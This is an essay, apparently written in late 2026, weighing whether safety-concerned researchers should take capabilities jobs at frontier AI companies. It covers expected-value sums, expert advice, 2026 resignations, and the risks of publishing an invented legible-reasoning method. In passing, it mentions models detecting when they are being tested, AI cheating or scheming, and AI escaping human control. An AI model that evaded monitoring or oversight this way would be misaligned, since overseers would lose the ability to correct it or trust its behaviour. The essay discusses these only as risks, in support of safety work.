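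The rule for replaceable work applies here too. If other people would have given equally persuasive warnings when AI reached the same level, the safety-minded companies made both the warnings and the danger arrive earlier, and governments gained no extra time to prepare. If Google and Meta would have built the same systems a year later while denying the risk, the warnings may have been worth more than the lost year. The companies' leaders warned about the systems they were building, which is consistent with either case.

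Future decisions will be easier to judge because outsiders can see more of the alternatives. Anthropic now has an unreleased model well ahead of its best product. It could use the model to build a successor as quickly as possible, or give up some of its lead to find out whether the model is safe.

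## Should a safety-minded researcher do capabilities work?

When a company decides to build a stronger model, it needs people to do the work, and each of them could refuse. For a researcher who worries about superintelligence, a job offer from a frontier company raises a narrower question than whether the company should exist. A harmful company may offer a job in which one person can do a lot of good, and a helpful company may offer one that mostly speeds up the race. The researcher also has to consider what they would do instead:

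value of taking the job = safety benefit − harm from faster AI − value of the best alternative

Suppose a job would do five units of good and one unit of harm, for a net gain of four. If a researcher could do six units of good elsewhere, taking the job would leave the world two units worse off than the other work would.

Much of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The careers organisation asked 22 people it considered well informed and knew to have a range of views, and published the 11 replies. Roughly three respondents opposed nearly all capabilities work, four were fairly favourable, and the others thought it depended on the job.

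### How much does one person speed up AI?

One of the favourable experts compared a new researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If everyone contributes equally, one more person speeds up the field by one part in 6,000, so a year of their work brings superintelligence about an hour and a half closer. In the version of Soares's model with an uncertain deadline, this lowers the chance of a good outcome by about four in a million.

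If a bad outcome kills all eight billion people alive, that added risk is equivalent to about 32,000 expected deaths. The benefits of safety work are on the same scale, so a researcher whose safety work makes a good outcome five in a million more likely has more than made up for the harm. The speed-up from an average researcher is therefore worth considering when choosing a job, but it is too small to rule one out.

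One of the opponents pointed out that the best researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress. If 100 people produced half of all progress, each would bring superintelligence nearly two days closer every year, 30 times as much as the average author. The same opponent also thought that talented people who choose safety over capabilities have double the impact, because they slow capabilities research as well as speeding up safety research.

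The effect also depends on who else would take the job. If the company has a fixed number of posts and the researcher declines, it will hire the next-best candidate, so only the difference between the two people counts. But if good candidates are scarce, the next-best one probably already has a capabilities job elsewhere, and accepting the offer then adds almost a whole researcher to the field.

A single insight that brought superintelligence six months closer could outweigh all of this, because it would hasten superintelligence as much as 3,000 years of work by the average author. One expert advised researchers who have such an insight to keep it from their employer. That may be hard for someone whose job is to find such insights, particularly if colleagues are working on the same problem.

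### The range of advice

The fullest case against capabilities work came from an expert who thought humanity would probably destroy itself if it could build general AI long before it knew how to control it. In the expert's view, bringing AI closer did far more harm than any good a researcher could do by learning about the field or influencing colleagues. The expert gave the example of an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without a general AI to study, or 10 years with one, when humanity survives for only five years after inventing general AI. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. If general AI is ten years away, any acceleration leaves the problem unsolved.

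This expert made an exception for teams that work in strict secrecy, understand the danger and can tell when a system is unsafe to use. But if several teams believe they meet these conditions, the most overconfident one decides what happens to everybody. The expert also expected most teams to publish enough clues to give away their discoveries, and to become secretive too late.

The expert who used the NeurIPS figures made the broadest case for doing capabilities work. Research on models' inner workings once seemed marginal to preventing catastrophe, but many people now consider it central. Other subjects that look like capabilities research today, such as how models can keep learning after training, may prove just as important. If worried researchers all specialise in the same few subjects, none of them will have the other skills when the field needs them. They will also have less influence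 on the engineers who must eventually put safety ideas into practice. The expert did not extend the argument to large companies or funders, whose choices can noticeably change the speed of progress.

This argument assumes that losing time now matters little compared with being well placed when AI becomes dangerous. That was easier to believe when the experts wrote several years ago than in late 2026, when the dangerous period may be about to begin.

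Several experts gave different advice for different jobs.

| Work | Advice from one or more experts |
| --- | --- |
| Junior technical job at a leading company | Often worthwhile for the skills, with precautions against losing your concern about the danger |
| Raising money for a company or publicising its advances | Probably harmful unless you strongly trust the company |
| Very senior job with the power to press for safety | Worthwhile if you use that power |
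| Making the training of large models more efficient | Avoid it unless it clearly helps alignment or you can limit the harm |
| Capabilities work at a small company behind the frontier | Probably fine if it doesn't undermine other companies' safeguards |
| Student project | Choose the one that teaches you most |

Soares and Bensinger's *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022) takes a stricter position. Bensinger wrote it from notes by Soares, who thought the world should ideally stop work that brings general AI closer until people understand alignment better. Soares knew this wouldn't happen, but argued that a researcher who stops gives humanity more time even if nobody else does the same. He did not want people to give up experiments, since they were still far from understanding the models that already existed.

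Soares thought researchers who wouldn't stop should at least keep their results private, even the fact that something is possible. Secrets leak, so private work still brings AI closer, but probably by much less than published work. He considered OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic more careful than some competitors, and praised OpenAI for publishing its plan for alignment. He still thought that being better than competitors did not come close to making up for the harm of adding another company to the field.

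His argument holds for the direction of the effect, because one person's restraint can slow AI without anyone else's cooperation. But it doesn't show that the effect is larger than what the same person could achieve inside a company, since that depends on the job.

### Skills, influence and information

A junior employee may learn a great deal while contributing little. One expert thought the value of that training probably exceeded the harm on many views, including some on which capabilities work is quite harmful. But the benefit comes later, when the person uses the skills for safety. Someone who joins a company in December 2026 to learn for two years won't be ready until the end of 2028, and by then AI may be doing most of the research. The case for learning on the job is therefore much weaker now, except for skills that take only months to learn or that will still be useful when AI does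 the research.

Employees can also influence their company. An expert who thought people worried too much about accelerating AI recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, and the rest on watching what the company does, asking for its reasons and objecting when necessary. The expert thought criticism was far more powerful from somebody who did excellent work. But in a capabilities job, excellent work also increases the danger by bringing superintelligence closer.

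Another expert proposed a numerical test based on trust between companies. Suppose company A fears that company B will betray it if B builds transformative AI first. An employee who honestly lowers A's estimate of that probability by 1% has probably done enough good to justify a capabilities job. The expert thought 0.1% might be too little and 10% would be more than enough. People who can't judge whether they are building such trust should stay out of capabilities research. Hardly anyone could measure a 1% change in a company's private beliefs, so the test is mainly useful as a reminder that a vague hope of influence doesn't justify taking the job.

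The third benefit is information, since insiders can see unreleased models and plans that outsiders learn about months later, if ever. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that after years of studying frontier AI from a distance, he wanted to test his ideas about alignment in practice and work with the people most likely to use them.

Safety-minded researchers at AI companies often can't share what they learn. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated unusual freedom to write about AI. He needs the company's approval to publish writing about his work there, but can otherwise write about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to limit him, and said he would regard serious limits as a strong reason to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying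 the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. An employee who hopes to warn the public has to consider the risk of losing the job.

### Money and the pull on one's own judgement

Frontier companies pay well, partly in shares. A researcher could donate the money to safety work, but owning shares also gives them a reason to want the company to grow. An employee with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million by warning about a new model if the warning delayed its release and lowered the share price by 20%.

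Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see his shares lose their value. A reader of his essay asked why he would accept equity at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that it was unsafe to continue training or using a model. Carlsmith had noted that ordinary investments in AI companies create a similar but less direct conflict. The objection is still a good one, because someone who judges a company's safety can avoid much of the conflict by declining a stake in it.

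Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up his equity in the company by leaving. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His choice is evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

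Colleagues can affect a person's judgement as much as money can. One of the anonymous experts noticed that people at capabilities companies tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and suspected that this was largely due to wishful thinking and conformity. Another could imagine a worried researcher making friends at OpenAI or DeepMind, coming to admire the models and eventually dismissing the danger, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. These experts recommended keeping friends who worry about AI, reading new work on the danger and spending part of a career outside the companies.

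The events of 2026 suggest that researchers can drift even when they understand the danger. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, but that people at Anthropic understood it well. They kept going because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also told Axios that he sometimes noticed what seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Friends who talk about extinction can keep a researcher from forgetting the danger, but they protect less against the belief that the race is inevitable, since they may share it.

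Before joining a company, a researcher can write down what would be a good enough reason to leave. Other people should be able to check whether it has happened, as they could if the company released a model after it failed a promised safety test. Someone who only promises to leave "if things become too dangerous" will have to judge what is too dangerous after years of pressure to keep going.

### Is a safety job different?

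A capabilities job at a frontier company might involve improving pretraining, while a safety job might involve testing whether a model deceives people. The expert most strongly opposed to accelerating AI to help "friendly" companies still considered the team as important as the company. Some companies with bad reputations have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large capabilities teams. Another expert advised candidates to ask for a safety job rather than assume that their only options are a capabilities job or no job.

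This reduces the direct speed-up but may not remove the harm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety work at these companies enables further scaling, or provides an excuse for it, without solving the hard problems of alignment. On this view, a safety researcher can help the race without writing any capabilities code, for example by fixing a fault that would have delayed a launch.

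Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, including the written description of how Claude should behave. He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such a description, however good it is. But he argued that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, and that the description affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought the work suited his background unusually well. These reasons suggest that he could do more good in this job than in most others, but they wouldn't support taking a pretraining job at the same company.

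Carlsmith considered Anthropic beneficial on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He did not think his decision depended on this, because he knew people who seemed to do good inside organisations that were much more likely to be harmful. That fits the formula for taking a job, which counts the difference one person makes rather than the whole company's record. But his reasoning is less convincing if the company uses its safety staff's reputation to win trust it doesn't deserve. He accepted this risk and tried to reduce it by saying publicly how far he disagreed with Anthropic.

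### Why people left in 2026

Coxon did pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This was the kind of job that worried the anonymous experts most. In his resignation note, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argues that anyone who tries to solve alignment at such speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He is optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thinks preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

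Coxon's complaint was mainly about where the race was heading. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. Models were also becoming harder to monitor because they could detect when people were testing them. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, so it reached far more people than an internal objection could have. It got that attention partly because he had worked at two of the leading companies, and later resignations may not get as much.

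Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thinks that even holding progress at its present pace would help, and that people can build the technical tools to do it. He doubts that politicians will act while the public can't see what happens inside the companies, because a company could lose control of its AI without anybody outside knowing. He therefore wants to show that independent checks are possible.

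Benton's move illustrates comparing a job with its best alternative. He could think his safety research at Anthropic was useful and still believe he would do more good at METR. But outside evaluators have limits too, since a company can keep evidence out of their public reports, as Anthropic did with METR's.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, quit after three and a half years at the company. In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (described in The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted frontier companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. He called OpenAI's culture broken in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David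 Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson objects mainly to learning by trial and error. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable. This matters when judging the value of influence, because a person can write careful reports for every launch and still have little effect on how often the company launches.

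Several other people who had led safety work at OpenAI left in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave jobs for many reasons, so we can learn less from their departures than from the explanations that Coxon, Benton and Robinson gave.

On 1 December Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, published an open letter to his former colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He thought the company's belief that only it would take the right precautions had sped up the race and made cooperation harder.

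### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October, Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

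Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay at AI companies. He concedes that they have real reasons, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. He also accepts that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He rejects both the argument that America must beat China to recursive self-improvement and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such AI safely.

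He also offers an alternative, writing that his own LawZero and similar organisations lack time and people. This is partly a recruitment appeal, but a researcher deciding whether to leave does need somewhere useful to go.

Bengio's criticism of safety teams is strongest if their purpose is to slow the race. But a team could reduce the danger without slowing it, for instance by finding a flaw that would have let an AI escape human control. If nobody is ready to build superintelligence safely, then nobody should build it, but it doesn't follow that one company's safety staff should leave while other companies carry on.

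The number of people who leave also matters. If one person on a safety team of 100 resigns, the company can probably fill the post. If 60 resign in a month, the company may be unable to finish its tests before a planned launch. Bengio's appeal could do a lot of good if the company then delays the launch, but a lot of harm if it launches with fewer tests. A researcher can't tell which is more likely without knowing how the company's leaders would respond.

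Some people who stayed agree with much of what the leavers say. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down, and that developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. Marks stays in the hope that safety research will make extinction less likely. Their replies show that staff can stay and still warn the public, though not that the research is working well enough.

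Carlsmith had made a fuller case for joining about eleven months before Bengio's appeal. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction or disempowerment, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought the benefits of superintelligence didn't justify building it with present knowledge, and that the only viable defence was that somebody else might build it anyway.

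He still saw two reasons for some safety advocates to work inside AI companies. A pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, so some people need to do that research. Companies can also help bring about a pause by sharing evidence of danger, setting an example in testing and supporting regulation. He acknowledged that Anthropic already employed a worrying share of the people who care about safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought this particular work was much better done there.

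Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is less categorical than he was in 2022. He is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Carlsmith shares some of this aim, since he supports restraint and hopes to help make it possible. Coxon similarly asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. An employee who stays because of the race but does nothing to end it falls short of all three men's standards.

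### What surveys of researchers have found

Alignment researchers seem to be less strict about mixed research than Soares is about capabilities work. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred of them, and they generally rejected the claim that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of also advancing capabilities. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent the field. The question was also about alignment research that might advance capabilities as a side effect, so someone could reject such a broad ban and still refuse to work on pretraining.

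In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, most of whom did not specialise in safety. They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

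The field was therefore almost evenly divided, even though many of its members saw some danger. Nolan reports that in a similar survey in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Some researchers presumably thought the benefits justified the risk, or that slower progress wouldn't reduce it. The answers to the 2023 question also reveal little about anyone's choice of job, because the question was about every project changing speed together, while a researcher who resigns slows only one.

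Opinion may have changed a lot since then, because researchers answered before AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems. The July 2026 petition by employees of frontier companies shows that many insiders now want a coordinated slowdown to be possible. The share who want this is unknown, because people chose whether to sign and nobody recorded how many saw the petition and declined. The petition also didn't cover whether worried staff should resign. To learn what employees think about that, a pollster would need a random sample of frontier company staff, a promise of anonymity, and separate questions about capabilities jobs and safety jobs.

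## How would one capability project be judged?

A researcher who is willing to do some capabilities work still has to choose between projects. In one invented example, a small team outside the frontier companies thinks it has found a training method that makes an AI's written reasoning stronger and easier for people to read. Stronger reasoning would bring superintelligence closer, but readable reasoning might let people catch an AI that is cheating or scheming before it does serious harm.

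To estimate how the project would change the chance of a good outcome, the team needs four numbers:

- *t*, how many years earlier superintelligence arrives, after allowing for what rivals would have done anyway;
- *v*, how many percentage points a lost year takes off the chance of a good outcome;
- *p*, the chance that a company uses the method where it matters, in the first system powerful enough to be a danger to everyone;
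- *g*, how many percentage points the method adds if that happens.

The sum is then

value = *pg* − *tv*

Suppose the project brings superintelligence forward by 0.04 years, or about two weeks, and each lost year lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. The harm is then 0.04 points. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the right company adopts the method, and that adoption would raise the chance of a good outcome by two points. The expected benefit is 0.1 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.06 points. If a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people alive, that gain is equivalent to saving about 4.8 million of them.

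If the project brings superintelligence forward by three months instead, the harm rises to 0.25 points and the total falls to −0.15. The project breaks even if it brings superintelligence forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. In the table, one number changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

| Input | First guess | Worse case | Total | Better case | Total | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
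| Earlier arrival | 2 weeks | 3 months | −0.15 | 1 week | +0.08 | 5 weeks |
| Cost of a lost year | 1 point | 3 points | −0.02 | 0.1 points | +0.10 | 2.5 points |
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 1% | −0.02 | 10% | +0.16 | 2% |
| Gain if adopted | 2 points | None | −0.04 | 5 points | +0.21 | 0.8 points |

Any one of the four can turn a good project into a bad one.

### How well does anyone know the inputs?

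Guesses about the value of an extra year range from about 0.1 points to more than 3, and the version of Soares's model with an uncertain deadline gives 2.5. At 2.5 points a year, the invented project does exactly as much harm as good.

The date is just as uncertain. A 3% chance that the team has found by chance something nobody else would have found for two years adds about 0.06 years to the expected shift, which cancels the net benefit.

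The 5% chance of adoption is the product of several guesses. The team might think there is a 50% chance that the method works on the largest models, a 40% chance that the right company then uses it in time, and a 25% chance that the reasoning still reveals what the AI is really doing after further training. If the last guess should be 10%, the product falls to 2%, and the project only breaks even.

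*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some evidence on whether strong reasoning and readable reasoning go together. The researchers took written reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave increasingly long pieces of it to two much weaker models and measured how often those models could continue from there to the right answer. They used only problems that all the strong models had solved, so the differences came from how useful the reasoning was to a weaker reader.

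More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be good at both. A weak model is only a stand-in for a human reader, and reasoning can be easy to follow without being honest. Still, the study suggests that companies won't get readable reasoning automatically as their models improve, so the invented method could still be useful.

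An existing method does part of this. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger model to solve school mathematics problems together with a weaker one. A coin toss decided which model wrote each word, and the researchers reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. The stronger model could succeed only if the weaker one could continue from what it had written. At first, the stronger model used a special notation, which the weaker one didn't use, in 99% of its answers. After 20 rounds of adjustment, it had stopped completely. When the researchers trained it alone in the same way, it kept using the notation.

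Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the weaker model. The training algorithm probably caused this, because accuracy also fell when the model trained alone, and a modified algorithm avoided most of the drop. The experiment used small, old models and one set of easy problems, so the results don't show that the method would work on a frontier model.

Tandem training makes a model easier to follow but not smarter. The invented project does add strength, which makes the project dangerous but would also persuade a company to use it. Suppose a version without the extra strength wouldn't bring superintelligence any closer but had only a 1% chance of adoption. Its value would be +0.02, compared with +0.06 for the stronger version. If losing a year does more than two points of harm, the weaker version is the better choice.

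The gain from adoption could also be negative, if readable reasoning makes the company confident enough to launch a dangerous system. If the method adds two points in two cases out of three and subtracts two in the third, the average gain is about 0.67 points, below the break-even figure of 0.8.

The inputs are too uncertain for the sum to give the team a reliable answer, but it does suggest what to find out first. A month of tests on a small model could show whether the reasoning stays honest under further training, and would hardly affect anybody's timeline if the team kept the results to itself. If the reasoning doesn't stay honest, the chance of adoption where it matters drops below 2% and the team should stop.

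### Publish, share or withhold?

If the tests go well, the team has to decide who should know about them. In 2023, researchers had a similar debate over interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Supporters of publishing said that alignment needs many people who can build on one another's work, and that newcomers and academics can't contribute to research they can't see. Published work also attracts criticism, which improves it.

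Opponents answered that a system is easier to improve once people understand it. "Hyena Hierarchy", which introduced a network meant to handle long texts with less computation than the usual design, credited interpretability research with inspiring the work. Such cases were rare, but perhaps only because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to be much use for either safety or capabilities. Others pointed out that making a network easier to understand usually makes it slightly less capable, so publishing such changes carries little danger.

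Some people in the field now want interpretability research to produce better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. It points out that close study of attention, the mechanism models use to relate one word to another, has already led to fundamental advances. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability to guide training, partly so that models share human values. The more these efforts succeed, the more interpretability will resemble the invented method, with the same mixture of benefit and harm.

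One suggestion from 2023 was to share riskier work with fewer people, ranging from a draft for a few trusted colleagues to a paper at a major conference. Another example of a known finding can go to everybody, but a new insight into why a design works may need to stay within a much smaller group. Publication can't be undone, and a few discoveries probably have most of the effect, so a team that has safely published five minor papers has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Some researchers thought this much caution could paralyse beginners, whose first projects were very unlikely to be dangerous. They also thought choosing good projects in the first place mattered more, since work too risky to publish is often not worth doing.

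For the invented method, the choice might look like this:

| Choice | Earlier arrival | Chance of adoption | Total if a lost year costs 1 point | Total if it costs 2.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold it | None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Share it with a few safety teams | 4 days | 3% | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Publish it | 2 weeks | 5% | +0.06 | 0 |

Private sharing gives up a little of the possible benefit and is much less sensitive to the value of time, but it works only if everyone keeps the secret. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up the arrival of general AI, calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. With five people at 95%, it would be 77%, so the number of safety teams in the second row has to be very small.

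Conjecture classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only particular groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. A new technical project starts as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Employees may not even reveal that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it released the policy. Anyone who leaks a secret on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job. The whole company reviews the rules every three months.

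The policy's great advantage is that it sets the rules before anybody has a discovery to be excited about. Its main limit is that it only controls who learns of a discovery. A frontier company could keep the reasoning method secret and still use it to train a more powerful model.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, also lists commercial reasons for a company to withhold safety work, such as a reputation as the only safe developer or a head start when regulation tightens. A company that worries about helping its rivals' capabilities may be worried about the world or about its market share, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Other companies then release models that the withheld technique would have made safer, or spend time rediscovering it. If three companies are equally likely to build the first really dangerous system, and one keeps the invented method to itself,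 the chance that the method is used in that system falls from 5% to under 2%, which is too low to justify a two-week acceleration.

The essay is more hopeful about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that lets companies share such information privately. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement there in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But from what was public, the agreement didn't seem to commit them to sharing techniques for dealing with those threats.

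### When the project is your own

The people who estimate these inputs usually want to do the project. They find the problem interesting, they will get the credit if it works, and they may have spent years learning the skills it needs.

Suppose the team could do any of 20 projects. If how much the team liked a project had nothing to do with its value to the world, its favourite would be the most valuable only one time in 20. The two are probably related, because people do better work on problems they like, but a loose relationship doesn't improve the odds much. The tallest player in a basketball league is rarely the best, even though height helps. A team that believes its favourite project is also the best for the world needs to compare it with the other 19. A project with a total of +0.06 is a poor choice if the same people could do one worth +0.1.

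One warning sign is a conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it change. For example, the team might first say that its method can't do much harm because rivals are only two weeks behind. Then it learns that nobody else is working on the idea, and says that this makes the project all the more important. Either defence could be right. But the news should have greatly increased the team's estimate of how far the project would move the date of superintelligence, perhaps by enough to make the project harmful on balance. If nobody on the team considered stopping, they probably hadn't based their decision on that estimate.

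A bias too small to notice in any one of these numbers can make the total negative. If the true shift in the date and the harm from a lost year are each 30% higher than the team thinks, and the chance of adoption and the gain are each 30% lower, the total falls from +0.06 to about −0.02.

The team could be biased and still be right. Accusing it of bias is unlikely to help, because its members can make the same accusation in return. It is more useful to ask somebody with nothing to gain to estimate the four inputs before seeing the team's figures. If that person gets −0.1 and the team gets +0.06, they can look for the input that explains the difference and argue about that.

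### The most optimistic team decides

Even an unbiased team can be part of a biased system. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the world, but each makes some error in judging the action's value. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the decision depends on whoever has the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

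Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose the invented method would really do harm, with a true value of −0.06 points. Several teams discover it independently. Each makes an honest estimate, with normally distributed errors that are typically about 0.06 points in either direction. A single team has only a 16% chance of mistaking the method for a good one. If *N* teams could publish it, the chance that at least one does is

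1 − 0.84^*N*

That comes to about 50% for four teams, 82% for ten and 97% for 20. A bad decision becomes more likely as the number of teams grows, even though none of them is selfish or careless.

In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this kind of choice. He realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and assumed, correctly, that others could work it out too. At first he decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge his decision to tell his colleagues. They are more critical of Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

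They propose three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and discuss it first. This can be hard with dangerous research, because the dispute may be about whether to share the evidence at all.

The second is for each team to demand a higher estimate before it acts, just as sensible bidders lower their bids in case they have overestimated the price. In one version of the model, the possible actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of about half the typical error, and if four can, about the full typical error. The typical error for the invented method is 0.06 points, so a team with three rivals that gets an estimate of exactly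 +0.06 is at the threshold, and with more rivals it should hold back.

The third remedy is to let somebody else decide, even if you still disagree. In the model, almost any fixed rule works, including one that leaves the decision to the tallest person, but a majority vote works better. If five teams could publish the harmful method, there is a 58% chance that at least one does, but only a 3% chance that at least three vote to publish it.

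A vote corrects only the errors that differ between voters. AI researchers who read the same essays and want the same discoveries may all overestimate the same thing. It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. So a vote among the teams able to build a powerful training method would leave out many of the researchers who avoided capabilities work because they thought it was dangerous.

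Scientists have made such decisions together before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks. The pause lasted until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for the work. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons and to seek outside advice on them.

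The curse also works in reverse when everybody has to agree, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Conjecture's rule that everyone on a project must approve its publication has this weakness. If the method's true value were +0.06 points and five team members judged it with the same typical error, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them blocked it. That may be worth accepting to avoid a mistake that nobody can undo, but it will also keep some useful safety work from being published.

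*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of people who act alone, and observes that people often bring up the curse to stop somebody else from doing something. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the hardest case for their own side, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm when people deferred too much to authority. That defence of acting alone is weak for AI research, where companies and conferences reward whoever is first.

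The AI Futures Project's Plan A would replace the most optimistic team's judgement with a joint one. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes its central mechanism, in which developers in all participating countries see one another's research, discuss anything that worries them, and perhaps agree to ban it. But every developer would learn about a new method before anyone had decided whether it was safe, so the plan depends on being able to enforce a ban.

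Until something like that exists, the team can set up a small version itself. Before training starts, it could ask five outside reviewers to estimate the inputs separately, and promise to follow the median result. It could also name a finding that would end the project, such as that people who read the new model's reasoning catch no more cheating than before. Much of the reviewers' work would still be guesswork. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September 2026, Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. The reviewers should therefore publish their reasons along with their estimates, unless the reasons would give the method away.
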